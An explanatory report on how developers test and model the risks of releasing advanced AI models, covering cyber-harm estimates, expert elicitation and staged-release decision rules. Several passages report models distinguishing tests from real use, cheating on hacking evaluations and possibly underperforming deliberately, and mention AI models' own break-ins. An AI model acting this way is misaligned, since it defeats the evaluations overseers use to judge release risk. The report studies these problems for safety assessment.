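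Failures can also mislead testers about which ability a model lacks. In April 2026 Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI said the model had got stuck in the office network, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack the equipment. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

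Some models now behave differently when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Loopholes can also make a model look more capable than it is, so Wallace and colleagues blocked websites with solutions to the hacking exercises when they gave gpt-oss a web browser. In July 2026 AISI said it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Testers have to read records of what the model did as well as the final score, because a solution copied from the internet is little evidence that the model could hack a new target.

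### Capabilities that improve after release

Even a careful test covers a model only with the tools and methods available at the time. People can later connect the same model to a browser, a scientific database or software that breaks a long job into manageable parts. Hong and colleagues give the example of Biomni Lab, a specialised biology system that makes fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, one of the main weaknesses of the models in their trial. They also expect novices to get better at using AI.

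Fine-tuning can restore abilities that a developer tried to leave out. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering dangerous data out of the training of open protein models worked, but that fine-tuning might undo it. OpenAI had also reduced the biological data in gpt-oss's training. Wallace and colleagues found no clear loss of biological ability compared with a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction, so an attacker had little to restore.

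A developer that publishes weights can repeat the tests when new tools appear, but can't act on the results for copies already downloaded. It therefore needs a margin between the capability it measures before release and the level it would consider unacceptable. To estimate how large that margin should be, it could use today's tools and fine-tuning methods to retest a model it released a year ago, and see how much the scores have risen.

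## How do scenarios turn evidence into an estimate of harm?

A developer needs more than a test score to estimate how much harm a release would cause. If a model takes over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, the developer still has to estimate who would use it in real attacks, how often, and how much harm each successful attack would do. Risk modelling is a way to make these estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes it as laying out the steps that lead from a first event to a harm, and then estimating how likely and how severe they are.

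### Six steps, applied to a ransomware gang

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* divides this work into six steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* models nine cyberattack scenarios this way. In one of them, a criminal group breaks into small companies through their internet-facing software, encrypts their files and threatens to publish stolen data unless they pay.

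The researchers first defined each scenario by its actor, target and method, and their lists allowed 560 combinations. They kept mainly attacks that had been common and that they expected AI to make easier, and dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. Zhang wants developers to write down their assumptions about the attacker before they test a model, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial.

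The second step is to build a model of the attack from four quantities: how many groups try it, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful one does. The researchers split the chance of success by stage of the attack, such as getting in, running malicious code and moving between machines. They took the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics.

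Third, they estimate all of these quantities for the baseline without AI. They used figures from government agencies, police, security companies and the press, and many of these figures were two or three years old. An expert then reviewed each scenario. To check that one reviewer was reading critically, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three.

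The fourth step is to choose indicators, which are measurements of a model that give evidence about the quantities in the scenario. The researchers used two sets of tasks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real flaws in software). Neither tests whether a model can trick an employee into giving away a password, although several scenarios depend on this.

Next, experts estimate uplift using five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimate how likely the gang would be to complete a given stage, such as getting in, if that task were the hardest a model could reliably solve. A developer can then test a new model, find the hardest task it solves and look up the corresponding estimates without consulting the experts again.

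Finally, the researchers combine all the estimates into a figure for the scenario's yearly damage, using a computer simulation.

### Why required stages multiply and alternative routes do not

For a single scenario, the expected harm that AI adds is

N₁ × P₁ × H₁ − N₀ × P₀ × H₀,

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the chance that each succeeds and H the harm of a success. The figures marked 1 are with AI and those marked 0 are without it. The total is the sum over all scenarios. This is a more general version of the earlier formula for marginal risk, in which only the chance of success changed.

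Small changes in several factors compound. If 1,000 attempts a year succeed 10 per cent of the time and each success costs $1 million, the expected harm is $100 million. With 20 per cent more attempts and a success rate of 12 per cent, it is $144 million.

When an attack has several stages that must all succeed, its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose 60 per cent of attempts get into a network, half of those run malicious code, and 70 per cent of those gain administrator privileges. Each percentage applies only to the attempts that passed the previous stage. Out of 1,000 attempts, 600 pass the first stage, 300 the second and 210 the third, so the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 21 per cent.

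Alternative routes work differently, because an attacker needs only one of them. Suppose a fake email gets an attacker in 30 per cent of the time and a software flaw 20 per cent of the time, and the attacker tries both. Out of 100 attempts, 70 fail by email, and 80 per cent of those also fail through the flaw. That leaves 56 complete failures and 44 successes. Simply adding the two chances would give 50, because it counts twice the six attempts that would have succeeded either way. The general formula is

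1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

with another bracket for each further route. It assumes that the routes fail independently. If one security team blocks both, the true chance is closer to that of the better route alone.

These rules show where a model could matter most. Doubling the success rate of any required stage doubles the product, but stages that often fail have more room to improve. Raising a stage's success rate from 5 to 100 per cent would multiply the product by 20, while raising it from 90 to 100 per cent would add about 11 per cent.

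### A calculation for public access to Mythos

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) used the formula to estimate how much cybercrime a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. The estimate starts from a baseline of $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime damage without AI. This figure comes from a 2026 study by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined surveys of victims with data on security spending. Their 90 per cent interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were much lower, at $16.6 billion, but many victims never report a crime.

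Anterola and colleagues then divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords, they assumed 80 million attempts a year, a success rate of 10 per cent and a loss of $10,000 per success, which makes $80 billion. They assumed that the model would increase attempts by 20 per cent and that 12 per cent of the added attempts would succeed. The added harm is therefore 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion.

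They did the same for the other nine kinds. The table combines the ten into four groups.

| Kind of attack | Harm without AI, $ billion a year | Added by public access, $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Common crime: phishing, simple malware, payment fraud, ransomware against small firms | 260 | 49.65 |
| Ransomware and data theft against large firms | 150 | 18.00 |
| Attacks using unknown flaws or a victim's suppliers | 60 | 0.24 |
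| Attacks on critical infrastructure or a whole country | 30 | 0.01 |
| Total | 500 | 67.90 |

Anterola and colleagues assumed that 60 per cent of attacks on large firms would succeed, because Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

To compare forms of access, they multiply the result by an *exposure factor*, which is the expected harm under each form relative to public access through the developer's servers. Public access has a factor of 1. The factor for any other form depends on how many attackers can gain access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can work and how often they escape detection. It also includes an allowance for leaks.

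| Form of access | Exposure factor | Harm added, $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 135.8 |
| Public access | 1 | 67.9 |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | 39.3 |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Internal use | About 0 | Less than 0.01 |

The factor for vetted users varies with the attacker. Anterola and colleagues set it at 0.001 for the least skilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, and at 0.09 for states, whose agents can pose as ordinary customers.

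They compare these totals with a limit of $1 billion a year. To bring the $67.9 billion total under public access down to that limit, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5 per cent of its current level in that scenario (1 / 67.9 = 0.015). Safeguards that prevented nine-tenths of the harm would still leave $6.8 billion. On these figures, vetting users would be enough, but ordinary filters would fall far short.

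### How far the result can be trusted

Anterola and colleagues say that they chose most of the inputs themselves. They adjusted the figures for the ten kinds of attack until the baseline came to $500 billion, so the individual figures aren't independent evidence. Some also look wrong, because together they imply that, without any AI, there would be about seven attacks a year that each cost $3 billion or more on average, which seems far too many.

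The exposure factors are also guesses, and the conclusion about vetted access depends on them. If vetting cut the harm from common crime to 2 per cent of its level under public release, instead of the assumed 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, the total would rise from $0.32 billion to about $1.2 billion and exceed the limit. A developer would need to know how often criminals get through its identity checks before relying on the lower figure.

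Nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from common crime, and this part of the estimate hardly depends on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion in harm. Many models would therefore exceed the $1 billion limit under public access, so exceeding it is little evidence that a new model is more dangerous than its predecessors. The total rises to $55.9 billion for a model that completes the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. If such a model were already public, releasing one at the level of Mythos Preview would add $12 billion, which is much closer to the marginal risk of the decision than the full $67.9 billion.

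The calculation also leaves out the extra harm existing criminals could do with the model, because it applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts. If existing criminals' success rates in common crime and attacks on large firms rose to the same levels, the added harm would be about $164 billion.

On the other hand, the 60 per cent success rate against large firms is probably too high, because AISI's simulated network had no active defences. When Anterola and colleagues multiplied estimates for each stage of such an attack, they got 8.4 per cent. They don't resolve the discrepancy. With the lower rate, the harm added by attacks on large firms falls from $18 billion to $2.5 billion, and the total falls to about $52 billion.

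#### One year's total and one disaster

The $1 billion limit comes from a California law, SB-53, which applies it to damage from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues compare it with a yearly total and acknowledge that the two measures differ. The $19.2 billion from phishing, for example, consists of about 1.9 million losses of $10,000 each.

Only the attacks in the table's last group cost more than $1 billion each on average. With the authors' inputs, public access adds about one such successful attack every 380 years. It also adds about one attack through a supplier every three years. These cost $500 million on average, though a few might cost more than $1 billion. A government that mainly wants to prevent disasters would learn more from these frequencies than from the $67.9 billion total. One that wants to reduce crime would use the total, but would have no particular reason to set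 the limit at $1 billion.

#### What defenders do with the same model

In the main calculation, AI gives defenders no help. Anterola and colleagues call this a weakness, because defensive AI is probably most advanced against common crime, which accounts for most of the estimated harm. They recalculated the total with defenders preventing part of the added common crime. The last column shows how far exposure would have to fall in each case to stay under $1 billion.

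| Share of added common crime prevented | Harm added, $ billion a year | Exposure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.9 | 1.5% |
| 25% | 55.5 | 1.8% |
| 50% | 43.1 | 2.3% |
| 75% | 30.7 | 3.3% |
| 100% | 18.25 | 5.5% |

Even in the last row, public access adds $18.25 billion, or 18 times the limit, but nearly all of that comes from attacks on large firms with a success rate of 60 per cent. If the success rate is 8.4 per cent, the figure falls to about $2.8 billion. If worldwide damage is also at the bottom of its range, the figure falls to less than $0.6 billion. Public access still exceeds the limit under each of these changes alone, but not under all three together.

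These offsets also understate what defence could achieve, because they count only reductions in the harm that the model adds. Companies could also use the model to find their own weaknesses and stop ordinary attacks. If this reduced the $500 billion baseline by 14 per cent, it would outweigh the whole $67.9 billion, and a public release would lower total harm. Nobody has shown that it would have this effect, and giving the model only to vetted defenders might bring much of the same benefit with far less exposure. But a calculation that omits this benefit can't show that a release does more harm than good.

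### Why the method gives no number for biology

Anterola and colleagues also applied the method to biological weapons, measuring harm in casualties instead of dollars, and concluded that there were too few data for an estimate. In cybersecurity, researchers can check all three factors against incident records and correct a bad guess. Sophisticated biological attacks, however, have been so rare in modern times that researchers have no usable rate of attempts, observed rate of success or typical number of casualties.

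The scenarios divide a biological attack into six stages: planning, acquiring a pathogen, modifying it, preparing it for use, spreading it and avoiding detection. Most tests of AI models cover planning and part of modification. There are no agreed tests for preparing or spreading a pathogen, although these stages could matter most.

Better planning can multiply the risk of an attack even if the physical stages remain difficult. Suppose the physical stages together succeed once in 1,000 attempts and planning succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Perfect planning would then raise the overall chance of success fivefold, from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,000. Anterola and colleagues make a version of the argument that planning matters little while the physical stages remain difficult. The argument is correct about the maximum risk, since no improvement in planning could raise the chance above 1 in 1,000.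 But for an attack that could kill a million people, a fivefold increase would be very serious even though success remained unlikely.

The physical stages may also protect less than they appear to. An attacker might acquire a pathogen by ordering synthetic DNA, stealing a sample or finding it in nature, so the overall chance of acquiring one is higher than the chance by any single route. Laboratory robots and AI design tools could also make the physical stages easier. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the protection from these stages as temporary and in need of regular checks.

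Researchers could still estimate a range when they don't know the exact number. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes semi-quantitative methods, which attach numbers to categories such as "unlikely" or "severe". One proposal for AI uses bands that each span a factor of ten. A developer could use such bands to compare a biological risk with other risks, but the bands would still depend on experts' judgement.

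### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Experts' first guesses often differ widely, and a confident speaker can sway a meeting. The Delphi method, which dates from the 1960s, reduces these problems. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's main features as repeated rounds of estimates, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction between the experts.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* used a modified version for the ransomware gang. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert made estimates alone, discussed them with the others in an online workshop and then revised them. For every quantity, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Each expert had to make 50 of these estimates to cover ten quantities at five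 levels of AI ability, and the whole process took weeks or months.

The experts differed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance that a stage would succeed. Unlike a probability, which can't exceed 1, a guess about how many more criminals will turn to ransomware has no upper limit. The experts also differed more about these quantities when the imagined model was more capable, so their estimates were least reliable for the future models that a developer would most want to know about.

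The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as one would expect if they knew they were in a minority. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts may therefore have been overconfident, but the group's average could also have been wrong.

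For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the panel with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they told to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert then checked for implausible answers. In the ransomware gang scenario, which had both human and simulated estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6 per cent of the human ones, but the simulated experts' estimates of the other quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences compounded, so the human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

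In seven of the nine scenarios, the models of late 2025 raised expected harm by helping attackers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that attackers gained new abilities in some scenarios, while in others they worked faster or needed less skill to start.

In the remaining two scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to lower the risk. The reason given by the simulated experts was that current AI tools might mislead or slow skilled attackers. However, the researchers think part of the decrease came from the method. The original estimates without AI had wide ranges with a long tail of high values. The language model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical, which lowers the average even if AI changes nothing. A developer shouldn't take these two results as evidence that a model is safe for such uses.

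Elicitation is even harder for biology. A cybersecurity expert can check an estimate of the number of ransomware attacks against incident reports, but a biologist has no comparable record. Anterola and colleagues know of no published biological exercise that covers every stage, measures each against a clear baseline and is accepted across companies. The closest is a controlled experiment by the research organisation RAND in 2024, which found no significant difference between attack plans made with a language model and plans made with the internet alone. The experiment assessed whole plans, so it doesn't provide the missing numbers for each stage, and the models it used are now old. A group led by FAR.AI is working on an exercise for the European Union.

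### From single guesses to ranges

Multiplying best guesses gives a single number with no indication of how wrong it might be. That number can also be much lower than the expected harm, which is an average over possible outcomes. Suppose an estimate has four factors, and each is equally likely to be a third of its best guess, equal to it, or three times as high. The product of the best guesses is the median result, but the average result is more than four times higher, because upward errors add more than downward errors subtract.

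A Monte Carlo simulation avoids this. A computer picks a random value for each factor from its estimated range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The results show how likely each level of harm is, given the experts' estimates. In the cyberattack scenarios, the researchers took all the values in each run from the same expert, because an expert who expects many new attackers may also expect them to succeed more often. Mixing different experts' answers would hide this pattern.

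Anterola and colleagues have not yet run such a simulation. Their table varies worldwide damage but keeps every other input fixed. With worldwide damage between $100 billion and $1 trillion, public access adds between $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion a year. Uncertainty about the number of extra attacks and their success rates would widen this range.

A simulation can also mislead readers about next year's risk. The researchers' ranges describe uncertainty about the average harm, not how much harm varies from year to year. An attack that happens once a century and costs $100 billion costs an average of $1 billion a year, but in most years it costs nothing. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that the method probably underestimates risks dominated by such rare events, and recommends modelling them separately.

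### What a list of scenarios leaves out

The researchers chose nine scenarios partly because similar attacks had happened before. They knew this would leave out new kinds of attack, such as an AI agent acting without a human attacker, but in December 2025 they expected these to be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's own models came to light within that time. Such break-ins may still account for very little of the total damage from cyberattacks, but a developer that relied on the nine scenarios would have counted the risk from AI agents acting on their own as zero.

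Within a scenario, the calculation assumes that any route the researchers didn't think of would fail, although they acknowledge that a more complete version would allow for such routes. Describing each attack also took so much detail that they could cover only a few, and they don't estimate the total risk. A developer therefore can't add up a few scenarios to show that a model stays below a limit on total harm.

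Adding up estimates from separate scenarios can also count the same harm twice. Criminals use passwords stolen by phishing to plant ransomware, but Anterola and colleagues treat phishing and ransomware as separate. If one victim's loss appears under both, the total is too high. The total could also be too low, because treating them separately misses that easier phishing gives ransomware gangs more victims to choose from. The ransomware model similarly omits any link between the chance of success and the number of gangs, although easier attacks would probably attract more criminals.

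Some errors affect every scenario. If testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately does badly in tests, all nine estimates will be too low. Adding more scenarios would not help, because they would all use the same test results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes including this possibility explicitly and suggests that it could outweigh every other source of uncertainty.

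A precise result can hide all of these problems. Anterola and colleagues give their total as $67.90 billion, although its main input could be five times the true value or only half of it. They describe the calculation as an illustration. The researchers behind the nine scenarios also advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They publish the numbers so that other experts can identify which estimate they disagree with, which is difficult when a developer reports only that a risk is "low".

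Exact numbers can also be checked later. One of the ransomware models predicts that each gang will carry out many more attacks once AI can solve all the tasks in BountyBench, and the researchers expect security companies to be able to detect an increase that large. If there is no such increase, some part of the model is wrong, but even if there is one, AI may not be the cause, because criminals' methods, companies' defences and the available AI models all change at the same time.

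## How should one decide when the estimates are very uncertain?

Estimates of how much cybercrime public access to a model like Mythos would add range from less than $0.6 billion to about $164 billion a year, depending on a few assumptions. Research may narrow that range, but the developer has to decide before then. It needs a rule for choosing between options whose results it can't predict, and different rules can lead to different decisions about the same model.

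### One release under four rules

Suppose a model brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous, in which case a full release causes a single loss of 200. The expected value of full release is 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 200 = 0, the same as that of withholding the model.

The developer could instead limit access during the first period. The benefits of that period fall to 4, and a dangerous model causes only 5 per cent of the loss, or 10. If the model is dangerous, the developer discovers this with probability q before the second period and withdraws it. If it discovers nothing, it releases the model fully. The first period is then worth

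4 − 0.1 × 10 = 3,

and the second is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (1 − q) × (10 − 200) = 19q − 10.

The total is 19q − 7, so staging beats both full release and withholding only if q exceeds 7/19, or about 0.37. If the trial could never detect the danger (q = 0), the plan would be worth −7, because the developer would give up 6 in benefits, add an expected loss of 1, and then release the model anyway.

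This calculation assumes that the developer wants the highest expected value. The developer could instead cap the probability of catastrophe, for example by rejecting any option with more than a 1 per cent chance of losing 200. It could also require a safety margin, such as benefits of at least twice the expected harm.

A fourth rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between the result and the best result the developer could have had in hindsight. Withholding a safe model gives a regret of 20, while fully releasing a dangerous one gives a regret of 180, because the developer ends up with −180 instead of 0.

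| Rule | Full release | Staged release, q = 0.6 | q needed for staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | 0, level with withholding | 4.4, the best option | 0.37 |
| Benefits at least twice expected harm | 20 against 20, fails | 13.4 against 9, fails | 0.72 |
| At most a 1% chance of losing 200 | 10%, fails | 4%, fails | 0.90 |
| Smallest worst regret (20 for withholding) | 180, fails | 82, fails | 0.93 |

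The regret for staging is an average over the cases where the trial detects the danger and those where it doesn't. No rule favours full release here, and the rules differ mainly in how reliable the trial has to be.

Each rule has a weakness. The expected value depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure. Full release is worth 10 if the chance of danger is 5 per cent and −20 if it is 20 per cent. A cap ignores benefits, so a developer would have to withhold a model that slightly exceeded it even if the model were a thousand times more useful. Minimising regret can be used when nobody knows the probabilities, but because it ignores them, the developer would withhold this model even if the chance of danger were one in a billion. The size of a safety margin is arbitrary unless the developer has a record of how wrong its past estimates were.

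For frequent, limited harms such as fraud, expected value is probably the best guide, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel over many releases. A cap on risk is easier to defend for losses from which society could not recover, because later releases could not make up for them.

### A small chance of a very large loss

If the 10 per cent chance of losing 200 becomes a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 200,000, the expected loss is still 20, but nobody can measure a probability that small. Half of the experts might put it at 1 in 1,000 and the other half at 1 in 100,000. Full release is worth −180 on the first estimate and +18 on the second. If the developer averages the two probabilities, it gets −81, and the higher estimate accounts for 99 per cent of the expected loss.

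Critics object that this lets the most extreme scenario determine the decision. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. If the promised reward is large enough, handing over the wallet is the better bet, however unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise. Similarly, an opponent of a release can always describe a catastrophe ten times worse, and nobody can show that it is ten times less likely.

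Releasing a model also carries a very small chance of a large benefit, since it might help scientists stop a pandemic. If the chance of that were also 1 in 10,000 and the benefit also 200,000, the expected benefit would cancel out the expected harm. A calculation that includes remote disasters but no remote benefits will favour restraint whatever the model is like.

However, ignoring every chance below some cut-off doesn't work either. A thousand releases that each carry a 1 in 10,000 risk together carry a risk of nearly 10 per cent. A developer could also divide one risk into many narrow scenarios until each fell below the cut-off. A better test is whether anyone has described how the harm would happen and measured at least some of the steps. This test would separate a cyberattack that models have already carried out in simulation from a catastrophe that someone has only imagined. The objection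 also has little force against a risk of 1 or 10 per cent, because neither is a tiny chance.

### What the benefits are worth

A developer can't apply most of these rules without estimating the benefits. Some benefits require open weights. Researchers who study how a model works internally often need its parameters, which companies don't usually share when they run the model on their own servers. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire closed models, after which other scientists can't repeat experiments that used them. Safety filters can also block legitimate research, such as simulations of online behavior that include toxic speech.

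Privacy is another reason to publish weights. A hospital or a bank can run an open model on its own computers without sending its records to another company. Tse and colleagues also mention benefits for places without reliable internet access and for languages that commercial developers neglect. Defenders against cyberattacks can adapt an open model and use it on their own networks, without depending on a few suppliers.

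Open weights can increase competition too, because a new company can build on a leading model without paying to train one. If many products depend on the same closed model, they may all fail in the same way. Kapoor and colleagues argue that customised open models could reduce this danger. But a popular open model can create the same dependence, and Tse and colleagues warn that its flaws spread to the products built on it.

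Other benefits are smaller than they first appear. Without the training data, researchers often can't trace a model's biases to their source or check whether the data included the questions in a test. Developers of open models also get less feedback from users, which may slow improvement. And many people only want to use a model, which they can do through the developer's servers, so open weights may add little for them beyond a lower price.

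These benefits are as hard to estimate as the harms, because here too the developer doesn't know who will use the model or what they would have used otherwise. Suppose it expects between 100,000 and 10 million legitimate users, each of whom gains between $10 and $1,000 a year compared with using the next best model. The total could be from $1 million to $10 billion a year. Sales figures don't help much when the model is free, and some of the largest gains, such as a medical discovery, may go to people who never used the model.

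Risk and benefit must also be measured against the same baseline. A developer may argue that its model adds little risk because rivals already offer something equivalent. If so, the model probably adds little benefit too, since the hospital could use the rivals' models. The added risk and added benefit can still differ in size, though. A model for a neglected language could be very valuable to its speakers while adding almost nothing to what attackers can do.

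Delay reduces these benefits. If better models will make a model obsolete in 18 months, waiting six months to release it loses a third of its useful life. Thinking Machines Lab raises a related concern that if staged access moves too slowly, what defenders learn from one model will be out of date before they can use it. The company also acknowledges that the net effect of open weights on security is uncertain, since attackers could exploit many systems before anyone repairs them.

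### The value of waiting

Economists first studied this trade-off for environmental decisions such as clearing a forest. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and work by the economist Claude Henry showed that it can be better to postpone an irreversible project even when its expected value is positive. Postponing keeps the choice open, so the decision-maker can act on anything learned in the meantime.

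OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives a two-period example in which a permanently preserved forest is worth 320 if it turns out to contain something valuable and 60 if it doesn't. If the owner instead waits one period to find out, and clears the forest if its value is low, the result in the low-value case is 140 instead of 60.

Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely, and clearing the forest now is worth 200. Permanent preservation is worth 190 on average, so an owner who had to commit now would clear it. But waiting is worth 230, the average of 320 and 140. The gain of 30 over the best immediate commitment is the *quasi-option value*. This gain doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, because every figure is an ordinary average.

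A developer can't reverse the publication of a model's weights. If it serves the model from its own computers instead, it can still publish the weights later, and the model provides some of its benefits in the meantime. The developer therefore often doesn't have to withhold the model completely while learning more about the risks.

Waiting has no such value if the developer learns nothing from it, and it can also cause damage. In the OECD's example of climate policy, a country that postpones action avoids spending money it could not recover, but allows irreversible warming. Delaying a release can similarly leave defenders without a tool while attackers use another one.

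There is little evidence on how large the value of waiting is in practice. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which the value of waiting justified more conservation but mattered much less than properly valuing the forests' global benefits. By analogy, a developer might gain more from estimating harm better than from calculating more precisely when to wait. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for preserving flexibility holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but can fail when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

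### Learning by waiting and learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied similar reasoning to the adoption of AI across an economy. In their model, the new technology makes output grow faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some industries that adopted it can't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, so the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

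In the main example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will ever occur, and if it does, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using AI then can't abandon it, and the yearly damage in each of those is between one and five times its output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8 per cent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if AI raises growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

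Acemoglu and Lensman find that a more productive technology should spread more slowly, partly because they assume that a disaster does more damage when the technology is more powerful. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less. When they assume small damages, the result reverses and faster growth justifies faster adoption.

Those decades depend on how long a disaster would take to appear. If it would take two years on average instead of 20, with everything else unchanged, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula gives full adoption after about 12 years in the slower-growth case, instead of about 43. They stress that the right values are highly uncertain. They also assume that society is neutral towards risk, and cite work by the economist Charles Jones showing that the answer can change greatly without that assumption.

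Their most disputed assumption is that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how many industries use AI. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and considers what happens if harms become visible only through use. In that case, delaying adoption postpones the evidence about harms as well as the benefits.

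His model also has two periods. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 per period and, if AI is harmful, causes damage of 50 per period. Full adoption in the first period is certain to reveal whether AI is harmful, while half adoption has a 50% chance of revealing any harm. Without discounting the future, the best choice depends on whether adoption is reversible.

With a 30 per cent chance of harm, the first period of full adoption has an expected value of 10 − 15 = −5. If society can then abandon a harmful technology, the second period is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The total is 2, so full adoption is worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first period. If adoption is irreversible, the total is −10, and the best choice is not to adopt at all.

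If the chance of harm is 20 per cent and adoption cannot be reversed, full adoption and no adoption are each worth 0, while adopting half in the first period is worth 2. A limited start can therefore be the best choice even when harms appear only through use.

These results suggest different policies for different forms of access. A developer that hosts its model on its own servers can often justify releasing it to learn from how people use it, because it can withdraw the model if problems appear. It has much less reason to publish weights to find out whether they are dangerous, because it can't recall them. Withdrawing a hosted model only prevents further harm, so the option has little value if the first harm could be a pandemic.

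In practice developers learn in both ways. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for this in a model of a regulator and a company that may know more than the regulator and bear less of the harm. It finds that the regulator can best protect itself against the worst case with an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may expand in each period and changes as evidence arrives. Under some technical conditions, this is also the only equally protective policy that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

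*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) explains that without a firm cap, a company might repeatedly learn just enough to justify continuing when society, given the same evidence, would prefer to stop. A speed limit suits hosted models much better than open weights, because the developer of a hosted model can restrict the number of accounts.

### How reliable the trial has to be

In the earlier example, the 10 per cent chance of danger made full release and withholding equally good, so staging needed a q of only 0.37. The table shows the results for other chances of danger, with everything else unchanged.

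| Chance of danger | Value of full release | Value of staged release | Best of the three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | 11.9 + 1.9q | Full release, whatever q is |
| 5% | 10 | 3.5 + 9.5q | Staged if q is above 0.68, otherwise full |
| 10% | 0 | 19q − 7 | Staged if q is above 0.37 |
| 20% | −20 | 38q − 28 | Staged if q is above 0.74, otherwise withhold |

A trial is most useful when the decision whether to release is close. If the model is very probably safe, the benefits lost by running a trial outweigh the harm it would prevent. If danger is more likely, the trial has to be very reliable before the developer can treat finding no problems as a reason to release the model more widely.

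The plan also commits the developer to full release whenever the trial finds nothing, which isn't always wise. With a 10 per cent chance of danger and q = 0.4, the whole plan is worth 0.6, but stopping after the limited period is worth 3. For full release to be better than stopping, q must exceed 0.53. If the developer could keep access limited for another period on the same terms, q would have to exceed about 0.71 to justify full release. These thresholds would be lower if full release brought benefits for many more periods.

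### When any one of several developers can release

The discussion so far has assumed that a single developer decides. If several developers have similar models and any of them could publish the weights, the most optimistic one determines whether such a model is released. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too many harmful releases even if every developer cares only about the common good.

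Suppose publication would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Each developer independently estimates this value with a normally distributed error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. One developer has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publication is beneficial. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is about 50 per cent with four developers and 82 per cent with ten. The risk rises even though no developer is biased, because publication happens if even the most optimistic developer alone decides to go ahead.

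Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so earlier but hadn't. Austin expected little harm, but the rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Developers can correct for this problem by sharing their evidence or by taking a vote. With five developers in the same example, the chance that a majority wrongly favours publication is about 3 per cent, compared with 58 per cent that at least one does. If they can't communicate, each can demand a higher estimate before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that in a group of four, each should release only if its own estimate exceeds 1, rather than 0. (This assumes that the true values of possible releases also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1.)

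Giving every developer a veto would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic estimate would determine the outcome and society would lose useful models. For example, if publication had a true value of +1, there would be a 50 per cent chance that at least one of four developers wrongly blocked it.

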